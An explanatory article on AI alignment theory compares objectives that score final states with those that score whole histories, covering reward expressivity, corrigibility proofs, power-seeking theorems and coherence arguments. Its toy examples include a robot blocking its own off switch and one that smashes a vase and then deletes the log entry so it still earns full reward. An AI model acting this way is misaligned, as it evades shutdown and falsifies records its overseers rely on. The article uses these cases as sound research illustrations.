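# State-based and history-based objectives in AI alignment proposals

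## What is the difference between valuing states and valuing histories?

In artificial intelligence, an *objective* is a rule for scoring what an agent brings about. Some objectives score only the final state of the world. Others score the whole sequence of events that led to it, sometimes including the agent's own actions. A firm that pays a courier for each parcel on a doorstep is scoring end states. If it also docks his pay for every red light he runs, it is scoring histories, because the delivered parcels don't show which lights he ran.

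AI safety researchers care about this choice because much of what people want from an agent concerns how it acts as well as the outcome it reaches. An owner may want to be able to switch her robot off at any moment, which requires more than a switch that still works when the robot finishes. Several proposals for building such agents include mathematical proofs, and a proof about an objective that takes the whole history as input can fail if the designer gives it only the last state.

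### Agents, policies and rewards

An *agent* repeatedly takes an *action* in an environment and receives an *observation* back. For a robot, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes, the actions are movements of the motors in its limbs and wheels and data packets that it sends over a network. The observations are data from cameras and other sensors. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) writes the record of observations and actions as a sequence $o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, \dots$ and calls it a *history*. A *policy* maps the history so far to the next action, or to probabilities over actions. The environment maps the history so far to probabilities over the next observation. Together, the policy and the environment determine how likely each full history is.

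Much of the theory uses a simpler setting, the *Markov decision process*. The agent observes the complete *state*, a description of the world at one time, and the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state and the action. How the world reached its present state may still affect how good the episode was.

In *reinforcement learning*, where agents learn by trial and error, each step yields a number, the *reward*, and a policy does well if its rewards add up to a large total. *Discounting* makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of general reinforcement learning, defines the value of a policy as the expected sum of discounted future rewards, given the history so far, where "expected" means an average weighted by probability. Decision theorists take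 the same kind of average over *utility*, a number that measures how desirable an outcome is. The orthodox theory, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), is that one should prefer the option with the highest expected utility.

### Five objectives and how they nest

Take an episode that starts in state $s_0$ and runs for $T$ steps. At step $t$ the agent observes $o_t$ in state $s_t$ and takes action $a_t$, and the world moves to $s_{t+1}$. Five kinds of objective recur in the alignment literature:

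- A *final-state objective* scores only where the episode ends: $U = u(s_T)$.
- A *state-based reward* scores every state along the way and adds the scores up: $U = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t R(s_t)$.
- A *Markov reward* scores every step by its state, action and next state: $U = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$.
- An *observation-history objective* assigns one number to the whole sequence of observations, $U(o_0, o_1, \dots, o_T)$. The number need not break up into a sum over steps, and the sequence holds no separate record of actions.
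- An *action-observation-history objective* assigns one number to everything the agent saw and did: $U(o_0, a_0, o_1, \dots, a_{T-1}, o_T)$.

A final-state objective is a special case of a state-based reward only if the state shows that the episode is over. The designer can then give a reward of $u(s)$, scaled up to undo the discount, in closing states and zero before them. Otherwise, a reward meant for a robot that ends the episode at the door also goes to one that stands there at noon and leaves before the episode ends. Every state-based reward is a Markov reward that ignores the action, but not every Markov reward is state-based, since a Markov reward can penalize an action that leaves no trace in the state.

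Markov rewards and observation-history objectives overlap, and neither contains the other. When two actions lead to the same next state, a Markov reward can price them differently and an observation-history objective cannot. An observation-history objective can give the same last step a different worth depending on what came before it, which is beyond a Markov reward. The action-observation-history objective contains all the others as long as the observations reveal the state. (If they don't, a designer who knows the environment can still score each history by averaging over the states it leaves possible, and this ranks policies in the same order.)

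In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered three things a designer might want to specify: a set of acceptable behaviours, a partial ordering of behaviours, and a partial ordering of trajectories. For each, they proved that there are instances no Markov reward function captures. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines three narrower classes of task: multi-objective, risk-sensitive and modal. "Modal" is a term from logic for what is possible as opposed to what is actual.

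The notation in this literature can mislead readers about whether an objective values states or histories. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) defines all its utilities as functions on histories, including those whose formulas use only part of the history. A function's declared type is therefore little help, and readers have to check which parts of the input can affect the score.

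### What would have happened otherwise

All five objectives are fixed functions of what happened. A *counterfactual-dependent objective* scores an episode partly on what would have happened under other actions or events. If $h$ is the actual history and $h^b$ is the history that would have followed from some baseline behaviour $b$, such as standing still, the score is $U(h, h^b)$. An objective is of this kind if its score can change when what would have happened changes but every event in $h$ stays the same.

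*Counterfactual harm* (2022) draws this distinction for AI systems that make decisions on behalf of a user, such as choosing a treatment for a patient. It calls an objective *factual* if it is the expected value of some function $J(a, x, y)$ of the action, the context and the outcome. Expected utility and discounted reward both qualify, but harm does not, because it compares what happened with how the person would have fared under a default action. The paper finds that maximising almost any factual objective leads to harmful policies when conditions shift.

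Shifting conditions matter because a table of scores for histories can replace counterfactuals only in a single environment that the designer knows completely. There, she can work out every counterfactual beforehand and write the results into the table, so the objective no longer has to refer to them. If the environment changes and the table stays the same, its scores may no longer match the counterfactuals.

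Whether an objective depends on a counterfactual is independent of whether it values states or histories. For example, a penalty could measure the distance between the actual final state and the final state that would have resulted if the robot had stood still. This penalty takes only final states as input, but one of them is counterfactual. Counting the red lights in a drive requires the whole history of the drive but no counterfactual.

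### A parcel, a vase and an off switch

A robot has four steps to carry a parcel across a hall that contains a vase and the robot's off switch. In run (a), it leaves the vase alone. In run (b), it smashes the vase at step one and replaces it with an identical one at step three. In run (c), it blocks the off switch with a box at step one and removes the box at step three. In all three runs, the robot delivers the parcel at step four and nobody reaches for the switch.

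All three runs end in the same state, with the parcel at the door, a whole vase on the stand and the switch free. Under a more detailed description that included the shards in the bin, run (b) would end in a different state. The table applies one example of each type of objective, with arbitrary numbers and no discounting.

| Objective | Scoring rule | (a) | (b) | (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final-state | 10 if the parcel is at the door, the vase whole and the switch free at the end | 10 | 10 | 10 |
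| State-based reward | 10 for a state with the parcel at the door; −1 for each state with a broken vase or a blocked switch | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Markov reward | 10 for the delivering step; −5 for a step that breaks the vase or blocks the switch | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Observation-history | 10 if the last observation shows the parcel at the door and every observation shows a whole vase and a free switch; otherwise 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
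| Action-observation-history | 10 if the last observation shows the parcel at the door and the robot never struck the vase or blocked the switch; otherwise 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Counterfactual, final state only | 10 for delivery; −5 each if the vase or the switch ends up differently from how it would have with the robot standing still | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Counterfactual, whole history | 10 for delivery if, at every step, pressing the switch would have stopped the robot; otherwise 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

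In the top row, the three runs supply the same input, so every function $u$ must give them equal scores. The scores in the other rows reflect the designer's choice of $u$. A designer could also choose an action-observation-history objective that gives 10 for delivery and ignores everything else.

The state-based reward differs between the runs only because of the two states in which the vase lies broken or the box covers the switch. A slow repair therefore loses more reward than a quick one, and a robot that replaces the vase between one state and the next loses none. The Markov reward gives a single penalty for the smashing itself. The observation-history row assumes that the camera shows the vase and the switch. If the camera faces the wall until the delivery, a designer who rewards the absence of any *visible* damage gives all three runs 10. The action-observation history still includes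 the robot's own commands, whatever the camera shows.

Suppose the robot must also file a report after the delivery, either "vase broken" or "no damage", and the owner wants a true one. By then runs (a) and (b) are in the same state, so a Markov reward gives the same reward for filing "vase broken" in both and can't favor the true report in each. A history objective can, and so can a Markov reward if the designer adds a log of breakages to the state (state augmentation).

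In the counterfactual rows, a run's score can change even if its record does not. Suppose a draught would have toppled the vase if the robot's body had not happened to shield it. Every recorded state, observation and action in run (a) stays the same, but its score under the final-state comparison drops from 10 to 5, because the vase ends up whole when it would otherwise have broken. The same is true of the bottom row, which is the closest of the seven to what researchers mean by a *corrigible* agent, one that accepts correction or shutdown and neither prevents nor provokes it. If somebody had cut the wire behind the switch the night before, run (a) would score 0, though its record would be the same at this level of detail.

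### A theorem that leaves "outcome" open

The best-known result about rational preference is compatible with both kinds of objective. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a theorem about preferences over *lotteries*, which yield outcomes from a given set with given probabilities. The theorem uses four conditions. *Completeness* requires that any two lotteries can be compared, and *transitivity* rules out cycles of preference. *Continuity* requires that if B lies between A and C in preference, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. *Independence* requires that mixing the same third lottery into two others, in the same proportion, does not change how they compare. Preferences meet these conditions if and only if there is a utility function on outcomes such that the preferred lottery always has the higher expected utility. The function is unique once its zero and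 unit are fixed.

In the hall example, suppose the owner assigns a utility of 0 to a run with no delivery and 10 to run (a), and is indifferent between run (b) for certain and an 80% chance of run (a) with a 20% chance of no delivery. Then run (b) has utility $0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 0 = 8$. This works only if (a) and (b) are different outcomes. If outcomes are final states, (a) and (b) are the same outcome and have the same utility, so her utilities cannot reflect that she minds about the vase.

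The theorem permits either reading because it does not restrict what counts as an outcome. Bowling and colleagues use finite histories as outcomes and apply the theorem unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the description of each of an act's outcomes can include the character of the act itself, such as that it involves lying.

The description of an outcome can even include counterfactuals. In a puzzle devised by the economist Maurice Allais, most people prefer a certain \$2,400 to a gamble in which 33 of 100 tickets pay \$2,500, 66 pay \$2,400 and one pays nothing. Many of the same people prefer 33 tickets for \$2,500 to 34 tickets for \$2,400 when all the other tickets pay nothing. Together these choices violate independence, since the two pairs differ only in what 66 tickets pay, and within each pair those tickets pay the same on both sides. Bradley and Stefánsson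 (2017), whose theory the encyclopedia summarises, trace the pattern to a dependence on what would have happened, since winning nothing is worse if one could have had \$2,400 for sure. They let agents have preferences about counterfactual propositions, and expected desirability then fits the choices. A familiar objection to the whole theory is that the axioms no longer rule anything out if every apparent violation disappears under a finer description of the outcomes. In a deterministic world they rule out little anyway, since, as Shah observes in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, they require only transitive preferences over outcomes.

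Getting from a utility over histories to one of the narrower objectives takes further axioms. Bowling and colleagues identify the one that a Markov reward needs. With it, the utility of a history that begins with transition $t$ (an observation and an action) and continues with $h$ has the form

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

where the discount $\gamma(t)$ lies between 0 and 1 and may vary from one transition to another. An early event can thus add a constant, and it can shrink the gap between two continuations, even to nothing. It can never reverse their order. The owner who wants a true report needs just such a reversal, since "vase broken" beats "no damage" after a breakage and loses to it otherwise, so her preferences satisfy the four original axioms and break the fifth.

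Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, continue down the same ladder. Memoryless preferences give a reward per transition and a multiplier on the future. A stronger constraint gives the ordinary sum of rewards. A stronger one still gives, for goal-seeking agents, a difference in some function $\Phi$ of states, which they call a potential. Added up over an episode, such differences cancel except at the ends:

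$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the starting point is fixed, this is a final-state objective, which is the most constrained kind of objective. An argument from the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms to an agent with preferences only about final states therefore relies on an additional assumption.

### Three slippery words

The word *outcome* often introduces that assumption. Course slides from UT Austin describe outcomes as "states of the world", and slides from the University of Central Florida define utilities as functions on states. This simplification is reasonable for a lecture, but it is a stronger premise than the theorem requires.

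The term *consequentialist* is even more ambiguous. The online essay *Consequentialism & corrigibility* uses it for preferences about the state of the world after a course of action is over, or long after. The original version contrasted these with "preferences over trajectories", but the phrase confused enough readers that the author replaced it with "any other kind of preference". One commenter objected that a trajectory also consists of physical consequences, so preferences over trajectories are the purest consequentialism. The same commenter held that being able to switch an AI off is a counterfactual matter, because it concerns what would happen if someone tried. Another reply observed that well-known papers on indifference and corrigibility had always defined their utilities on histories, and that "preferences over future states" may have been a simplification for thought experiments.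 Moral philosophers use the word even more broadly, in a programme of "consequentializing" that recasts theories about duties as rankings of suitably described outcomes.

*Trajectory* sometimes means a sequence of states alone and sometimes includes the actions. The difference matters if a robot can smash and replace the vase between one state and the next. The states never show a broken vase, but the actions include smashing it, so only an objective that takes actions into account can penalize the robot.

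From here on, "outcome" means whatever an objective takes as input, either a state or a history. "History" and "trajectory" both mean the full sequence of events in an episode, and we note each time whether that includes the agent's actions. We use "consequentialist" only where an author does, and we specify which type of objective the author means.

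## Can every history-based objective be rewritten as a state-based one?

Every history-based objective can be rewritten as a state-based one if the designer can choose what counts as a state. If she adds the full history so far to each state, any function of the history is also a function of the last state. This is the most complete form of *state augmentation*. It doesn't change the best policy, but it changes many other properties that proofs and learning algorithms rely on, such as whether a state can recur.

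### The construction

Take an episode of $T$ steps in a Markov decision process, and replace each state $s_t$ with the augmented state

$$\hat{s}_t = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, s_t).$$

The augmented state $\hat{s}_t$ is the full history up to time $t$, including actions. When the agent takes action $a_t$ and the world moves to $s_{t+1}$, the next augmented state $\hat{s}_{t+1}$ is $\hat{s}_t$ with $a_t$ and $s_{t+1}$ appended. Its probability depends only on $\hat{s}_t$ and $a_t$, so the process is still Markov. For any utility $U$ on histories, the designer can then define the final-state objective $u(\hat{s}_T) = U(s_0, a_0, \dots, s_T)$.

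Calling the whole history the state doesn't change the agent's options. A policy that depended on the history still does, and it produces each history with the same probability. Each policy therefore has the same expected score as before, so the same policy is best.

A designer who wants rewards along the way can pay out the score in instalments. Bowling and colleagues give the formula for the reward of a transition $t$ that follows history $h$:

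$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h).$$

Without discounting, these rewards add up to the utility of the whole history minus a constant. Computing them requires a complete memory of the history, which a bounded agent or observer may not have, as Bowling and colleagues point out.

Including the history in the state creates a very large number of states. A robot with four actions has $4^{50}$ possible action sequences over 50 steps, or about $10^{30}$. Even in a deterministic world, where each sequence produces exactly one history, a table of the final augmented states needs that many rows. A computer that checked a billion rows a second would take about 40 trillion years to check them all.

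At least one proposal for a corrigible agent uses this construction, putting the history into the state. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) contrasts his model with an earlier one whose utility function takes the agent's entire history as input. His rewards each move from one world state to the next, which has the form of an ordinary Markov reward, but he also specifies, "for later notational convenience", that every world state contains a complete record of the world states before it. His states are therefore histories, though without a separate list of actions.

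Holtman's running example is an agent in charge of a car factory. Each petrol car earns it 2 until people press a stop button and −2 afterwards, and the formula has a separate branch for when somebody pressed the button earlier. A state-based version only needs to add one flag to the ordinary description of the factory, with three values: not pressed, just pressed, and pressed earlier. Holtman's simulator can't be working through complete histories one at a time either. With five actions and 25 steps, there are about $3 \times 10^{17}$ possible sequences, and Holtman reports that all the paper's simulations together take under two seconds on one 2.1 GHz core. That is enough time for about four billion cycles, so the program must skip or merge nearly all of the sequences.

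### What a Markov reward cannot express without a record

Abel and colleagues use a very small task to prove that some tasks have no Markov reward. It can be pictured as a robot passing two stations, each with a red and a blue button, and pressing one button at each. The robot's owner wants one press of each colour, in either order, so red-red and blue-blue are bad.

Suppose the reward is $r_1$ or $b_1$ for pressing red or blue at the first station, and $r_2$ or $b_2$ at the second. For any discount factor $\gamma$,

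$$\underbrace{(r_1 + \gamma b_2) + (b_1 + \gamma r_2)}_{\text{the two good runs}} = \underbrace{(r_1 + \gamma r_2) + (b_1 + \gamma b_2)}_{\text{the two bad runs}}.$$

The rewards for the two good runs add up to the same total as those for the two bad runs, so the good runs can't both score higher than both bad ones. This happens because the better button at the second station depends on the first press, a kind of reversal that Bowling and colleagues' fifth axiom forbids. The designer can solve the problem by recording the first press in the state. This splits the second station into two states, "arrived after red" and "arrived after blue", and the designer gives a reward of 1 for pressing the other colour in each.

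Another of Abel and colleagues' examples is a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever it picks. If the state is only a position, no Markov reward makes the four acceptable policies better than all others, but adding the last direction to the state lets a reward penalise every turn. No added record helps with a third example, which calls for a policy that would take a particular action in a state it never reaches. A policy that would act differently there produces exactly the same histories, so no score for histories can separate the two. Bowling and colleagues exclude such preferences by assumption.

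Abel and colleagues tested how common these failures are by drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, in environments that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no Markov reward that made exactly those policies optimal, and the share of such sets grew as the policies in a set became less alike. Their polynomial-time algorithm lets a designer check in advance whether a suitable reward exists, and constructs one if it does.

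Whether a state-based reward is enough depends on what a designer means by a task. If a task is a single deterministic policy that looks only at the current state, a Markov reward can always make it optimal. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate want the reward to rank all policies correctly, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best one, so the result depends on how the reward ranks imperfect policies.

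Risk aversion fails that test. Suppose an owner's utility is the square root of the money a robot earns in an episode, and the robot may take 5 for certain or toss a coin for 11 or nothing. With no earnings so far, the certain 5 gives a utility of $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$ and the toss averages about 1.66, so the robot should take the 5. With 100 already earned, the certain 5 gives $\sqrt{105} \approx 10.25$ and the toss averages 10.27, so the robot should gamble. Skalse and Abate prove that if two Markov rewards with a discount factor of at least 0.5 rank all trajectories in the same order, the returns of one are a positive multiple of the other's, plus a constant. A square root doesn't have that form, so a Markov reward can't express this utility using the original state alone. Adding a running total of earnings to the state (and a clock, if there is discounting) makes it possible.

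Including the complete history in the state does not help when an objective scores averages across episodes. For example, a robot might serve two households, and its owner might score a policy by the smaller of the two households' average daily deliveries. Serving either household alone gives averages of 4 and 0, for a score of 0. Tossing a coin each morning to pick the household gives averages of 2 and 2, for a score of 2. Under any utility on histories, the coin-tossing policy's expected score is halfway between those of the other two policies, so it can't beat both. The owner's objective is therefore not an expected utility over histories, so there is no history-based utility to rewrite. Skalse and Abate prove that a Markov reward can reproduce a ranking based on several average rewards only if the ranking is equivalent to ranking by a weighted sum of them.

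A record of the past also leaves out what could have happened. Skalse and Abate consider instructions that depend on what is possible, such as the instruction that an agent should always be *able* to return to its starting state. They prove that for each environment, some ordinary reward ranks policies the same way as such an instruction, but that no single reward does so in every environment. For the off switch in the hall, the designer would also have to include the wire behind it in the state.

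Besides adding memory, one can address the limits of a single reward by using several. Miura's *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several Markov rewards together can characterise any set of deterministic policies, though Bowling and colleagues note that this violates at least one of their axioms. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying objectives and finds none that is both dominantly expressive and straightforward to optimise. Arbitrary functions of the trajectory are generally intractable.

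### Keeping only the part that matters

Most history-based objectives depend on far less than the whole past. For the owner who wants a true report about the vase, it is enough to add one bit to the state that records whether the vase has ever broken, which doubles the number of states.

*Reward Machines* (2020) extends the bit to a machine with finitely many memory states. After each step, the machine updates its memory state based on the old one and what just happened. The reward is then Markov in the pair of environment state and memory state. In one example, an agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching an office, but breaking a decoration on the way moves the machine to a terminal state that gives no reward. A finite machine can't count visits to a place without limit, but about fifty memory states are enough to count them in a 50-step episode.

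A related technique expresses rewards as formulas in temporal logic. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (2011) gives the example of a reward of 5.2 the first time $p$ holds, and a reward of 7.3 at every step from the first time $q$ holds. An algorithm updates the formulas after each step, so the current formulas serve as a memory.

Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, identifies the smallest memory that, under his axioms, supports a step-by-step evaluation of a decision maker's history-dependent preferences. He merges two histories, each a list of past states and consumption choices, if they end in the same physical state, the decision maker is indifferent between them under every plan that could follow, and they remain equivalent after any further step that they share. An owner who cares only about the delivery and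 a true report can merge all histories that end in the same place and include a breakage. If she also minds each breakage, she needs a count of breakages. For agents that treat past rewards as information, *Minimal Markovization via Stable Quotients in Holonomy-Cover Decision Processes* (2026) describes an exact version that adds only the preceding state and action.

### What changes along with the state

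When the state contains the whole past, no state ever recurs, because every step lengthens the record. A robot that walks to the door and back ends up in a new state, because its record now includes the trip. After its first step, the robot can no longer obey an instruction to remain able to return to its starting state. Penalties for making states unreachable also change their meaning.

Learning suffers for the same reason. A learner that keeps a separate estimate for every state improves by coming back to states it has seen before, and among $10^{30}$ augmented states it will almost never do so. It would have to relearn how a door handle works for every sequence of events that can precede touching one. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) avoids this by keeping the physical state $s$ apart from the memory state $q$. The memory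 has no influence on the physics, so the probabilities split into two factors:

$$P(s', q' \mid s, q, a) = P(s' \mid s, a)\, P(q' \mid s', q).$$

Whatever the agent learns about movement in one memory state then holds in all of them.

The rewriting also changes which objectives are simple to write down. In the comments on *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, the essayist conceded that, if the laws of physics are reversible, ranking the world's states at some late time is equivalent to ranking the histories leading up to it, but considered this an irrelevant technicality. A preference for telling the truth right now would become a preference about the exact arrangement of atoms decades later, which nobody could write down. If the state includes a log of breakages, a preference for reporting them truthfully can be written in one line as "the report matches the log."

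Even the claim that the best policy survives holds only if the agent can still read the record after deployment. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) shows this with a small example. Chance first gives an agent 4 points on one of two objectives, and the agent then chooses which objective gets another 4. Its utility is the smaller of the two totals in that episode. An agent with a running total always picks the objective with no points and scores 4. Without the total, it picks the wrong objective half the time, scores 0 in those episodes and averages 2.

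The instruments that measured the rewards in training, such as motion-capture sensors, may be missing in deployment. If the designer substitutes predicted rewards, the record after the first step is (2, 2) in every episode. The agent never met that value in training, and the average is again 2. In a longer version of the example, the agent can take a route that always yields 3 on both objectives, which is worse than the 4 it could get with a working record but better than the 2 it gets without one. Vamplew and Foale therefore recommend training the agent on the predicted rewards from the start if the real ones won't be available later.

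### Who can write in the logbook?

An agent that can edit a record has a reason to do so, which is a more serious problem than a missing record. In the same comment thread, one reader argued that preferences about the future can already be preferences about the past, because states contain records. The reader imagined a world with an author's logbook that records every event as it happens. A preference about what the book contains far in the future is then, in effect, a preference about the course of events. The reader granted that this depends on accurate records, but argued that the world contains so many that nobody could secretly alter them all consistently.

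The essayist answered with two limiting cases. If the agent can hack the logbook, it will, and it behaves like any other agent that pursues a future state. If the logbook is perfect, the agent behaves as though it valued the course of events, but then it is more helpful to describe it as having preferences over histories and to treat the logbook as an implementation detail.

The formal construction corresponds to the perfect logbook, because its transition rule records every event by definition and no action can delete an entry. A physical log, however, is part of the ordinary state $s$, so the robot's actions can change it. Suppose the robot scores 10 for a delivery if the log shows no breakage at the end. A robot that smashes the vase at step one, deletes the entry at step two and replaces the vase at step three still scores 10. Other records, such as the shards in the bin, would help a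 human investigator but don't affect the score, which depends only on the log that the owner chose. To get the behaviour that the formal construction guarantees, the owner has to keep the log out of the robot's reach or make the score depend on evidence that the robot can't alter.

### The dispute over unrolling

Complete records also caused a dispute over theorems by the AI researcher Alex Turner about how many reward functions favour keeping options open, for instance by staying switched on. A commenter called ofer objected that the results depend on an arbitrary choice of model. In any environment, adding a logger that records the agent's actions and affects nothing else unrolls the graph of states into a tree in which every state has the same number of branches. Turner measures a state's power, roughly, by how well an agent starting there can do on average across many reward functions.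 If the rewards of different states are independent draws from one distribution, every state in the tree has equal power. It made no sense to ofer that a logger with no other effect on the physical world could remove the usual reasons for staying switched on.

Turner agreed that power is equal in the tree, but argued that the two models involve different sets of reward functions. A reward function defined on the original states still ignores the log when it is carried over to the tree. If the reward for each node of the tree is drawn independently, nearly all the resulting reward functions depend on the log. With a log, a designer can reward any sequence of actions by giving a reward of 1 if the log begins with that sequence. Turner challenged ofer to write a similar reward function using only the ordinary states of the video game Pac-Man, so that the best policy starts by circling the level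 counterclockwise. Such reward functions exist, but they are harder to specify without a log.

In ofer's view, the logger was no more special than a security camera whose footage is part of the state. In a deterministic world with reversible laws, the current state even determines which actions were taken, except where two actions have the same effect. Turner replied that a destroyed robot can no longer influence what the camera films, whereas the imaginary logger keeps recording the robot's choices.

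In *MDPs are not subjective*, Turner argues that the modeller has no free choice here, because the agent's implementation and the task's dynamics determine the model. This is convincing for a machine that already exists. If a robot's reward depends on a single camera frame, two moments with the same frame earn the same reward, however a modeller describes them. But a designer can still choose what the reward depends on before building the robot. For such cases, ofer suggested giving more weight to simple reward functions, since people are more likely to write those. Turner also expected real goals to be highly structured, but doubted that simplicity alone would exclude the log, because many rewards that depend on past actions are simple too.

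## Does the choice decide whether an agent looks coherent or seeks power?

The strength of two well-known arguments depends on whether an agent's objective is defined over states or histories. The first is that a capable agent must have consistent preferences, because others can exploit inconsistent ones. The second is that most goals give an agent a reason to stay switched on. Both arguments have force when the agent cares about states, but lose most of it when the agent can care about its own actions.

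### Paying a penny to go in a circle

*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an introduction to expected utility by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes a diner who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. He is about to get a mushroom slice and pays a penny to have pineapple instead. Before it arrives, the seller offers him two free swaps, first to onion and then to mushroom, and he accepts both. He ends up with the mushroom slice he was originally going to get and one penny less.

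Decision theorists call this a *money pump*. In an example from Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), an academic with circular preferences among three job contracts pays the dean \$20 for each exchange. After three exchanges, the academic has the first contract back and has paid \$60.

A *coherence argument* concludes from losses like these that an agent that avoids them must have consistent preferences. In the pizza case, the lost penny counts against circular preferences but not against any of the six ways to rank the three toppings. Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to quantities. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples and another for 3. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, which is 3 fewer apples than she started with. To rule out such losses, her trades have to fit some consistent price of oranges in apples.

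These arguments compare what the agent holds at the end with what it could have held. The diner starts with a mushroom slice and ends with a mushroom slice and a penny less, which any final-state objective that values money ranks lower. But if outcomes are histories, eating the slice straight away and eating it after three swaps are different outcomes, and the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms let him value the second over the first by more than a penny. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) gives the example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline hasn't pumped her for money, because she wanted the trip.

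It would be odd for a diner to enjoy the swapping, and if we know that he cares only about the slice and his money, the pump works. But we have to know this about him, because it doesn't follow from his trades. *there are no coherence theorems* makes a related point. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem needs no substantive assumptions, since it covers only what follows if preferences meet certain axioms. A money-pump argument is supposed to show that an agent should meet those axioms, and for that it needs assumptions that may be false. In the pizza case, one of them is that only the final holdings count.

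### A utility function for any behaviour

Coherence arguments entered AI safety through a line of reasoning that Shah describes and disputes. It holds that if humans could spot an incoherence in a superintelligent agent, the agent could also spot it and fix it. The agent should therefore look to us like an expected utility maximiser, which many people think is dangerous.

Shah's objection is that calling an agent an expected utility maximiser excludes no behaviour at all. Take any deterministic policy $\pi$ and define

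$$U(h, a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \pi \text{ takes action } a \text{ after history } h, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Over $T$ steps, $\pi$ collects a total of $T$. Any policy that acts differently at some step collects less, so $\pi$ is optimal. This holds for a robot that twitches on the floor as well as for one that wins at chess.

The construction needs a small fix if the episode can end early. Suppose the policy is to wait at step one and press its own off switch at step two, in an episode that could last ten steps. Following the policy earns 2 points. A robot that refuses to press the switch loses the point for step two but can earn the other nine. The designer can fix this by giving 0 points for every step from the first departure from the policy onwards. Refusing then earns 1 point, and the policy is optimal again.

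The construction is so permissive because it rewards actions directly. This is also why, as the previous section noted, a Markov reward can make any deterministic policy optimal if the policy depends only on the current state. A final-state objective can't do this, because it depends on actions only through their effect on where the episode ends.

### What final states rule out

*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) considers a deterministic world in which the agent sees the complete state and its action may depend on the state and the time. Only the final state has value. Wentworth and Lorell prove that some policies can't be optimal for any utility function over final states, except the trivial one that values them all equally and so makes every policy optimal.

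A commenter's example shows how the proof works. A building has two prize rooms, A and B, and an agent can reach either from the front door or the side door. The agent's policy is to pick room A when it enters by the front and room B when it enters by the side. If the policy is optimal, the first choice requires $u(A) \ge u(B)$ and the second requires $u(B) \ge u(A)$, so the rooms must be equally good. In a larger world, every such reversal adds an equation between two final states. If the equations don't link all the final states, some non-constant utility makes the policy optimal. If they do, the utility must be constant. An extreme case is an agent that could go anywhere at every step but always stays put, since its choices require each state to be at least as good as all the others.

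The proof works only if the two routes end in the same state. If the state records which door the agent used, then "room A by the front door" and "room A by the side door" are separate final states, and the policy is no longer inconsistent. As another commenter noted, the theorem also becomes trivial if the agent always starts in the same place and no two paths meet. Only one path then leads to each endpoint, so every path is the best way to reach its endpoint. The unrolling described in the previous section turns every world into a world of this kind.

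The proof also requires that the steps before the end carry no reward. If a designer can choose those rewards freely, they can make any policy optimal by rewarding it enough at each step. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that coherence is a nontrivial requirement when an agent optimises something far away from its present decision. They compare it to an electric field, which can take any form if charges can be placed anywhere but must satisfy stricter equations in a vacuum.

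This describes well where the theorem applies, but it doesn't show whether any particular AI will be that kind of agent. One reader complained that the theorem assumes a utility over outcomes, which coherence arguments are supposed to establish. Wentworth answered that a system must behave roughly like a maximiser over distant things to put much pressure on them, for instance by making and carrying out long-term plans. That seems right for a system that does little besides pursue distant outcomes. But a system can also make long-term plans while caring about how it carries them out, and then its utility isn't confined to distant states.

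### Pressure on the preferences an agent really has

Grace accepts that every sequence of behaviour maximises some utility function but denies that this makes coherence useless for predicting what agents will do. An observer can make up a utility function for the twitching robot, but the robot's own preferences may conflict with each other and with the twitching. Grace compares two parked cars. The couple in one is happy to sit there, while the couple in the other can't agree on whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. The second car will probably leave once the couple settles the argument.

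Her more realistic example is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for \$5 a week. It then agrees to pay \$7 for one that includes morning classes, and later accepts \$1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays \$6 for evenings only, when \$5 would have bought access at any hour. The assistant may have wanted exactly this sequence of deals. But if it wants the user to have money and a good membership, and weighs them differently from one offer to the next, both it and its makers have a reason to change it. More consistent competitors may also displace it. Grace expects such changes to make agents more goal-directed on average, because an agent that pushes for something one day and against it the next wastes effort.

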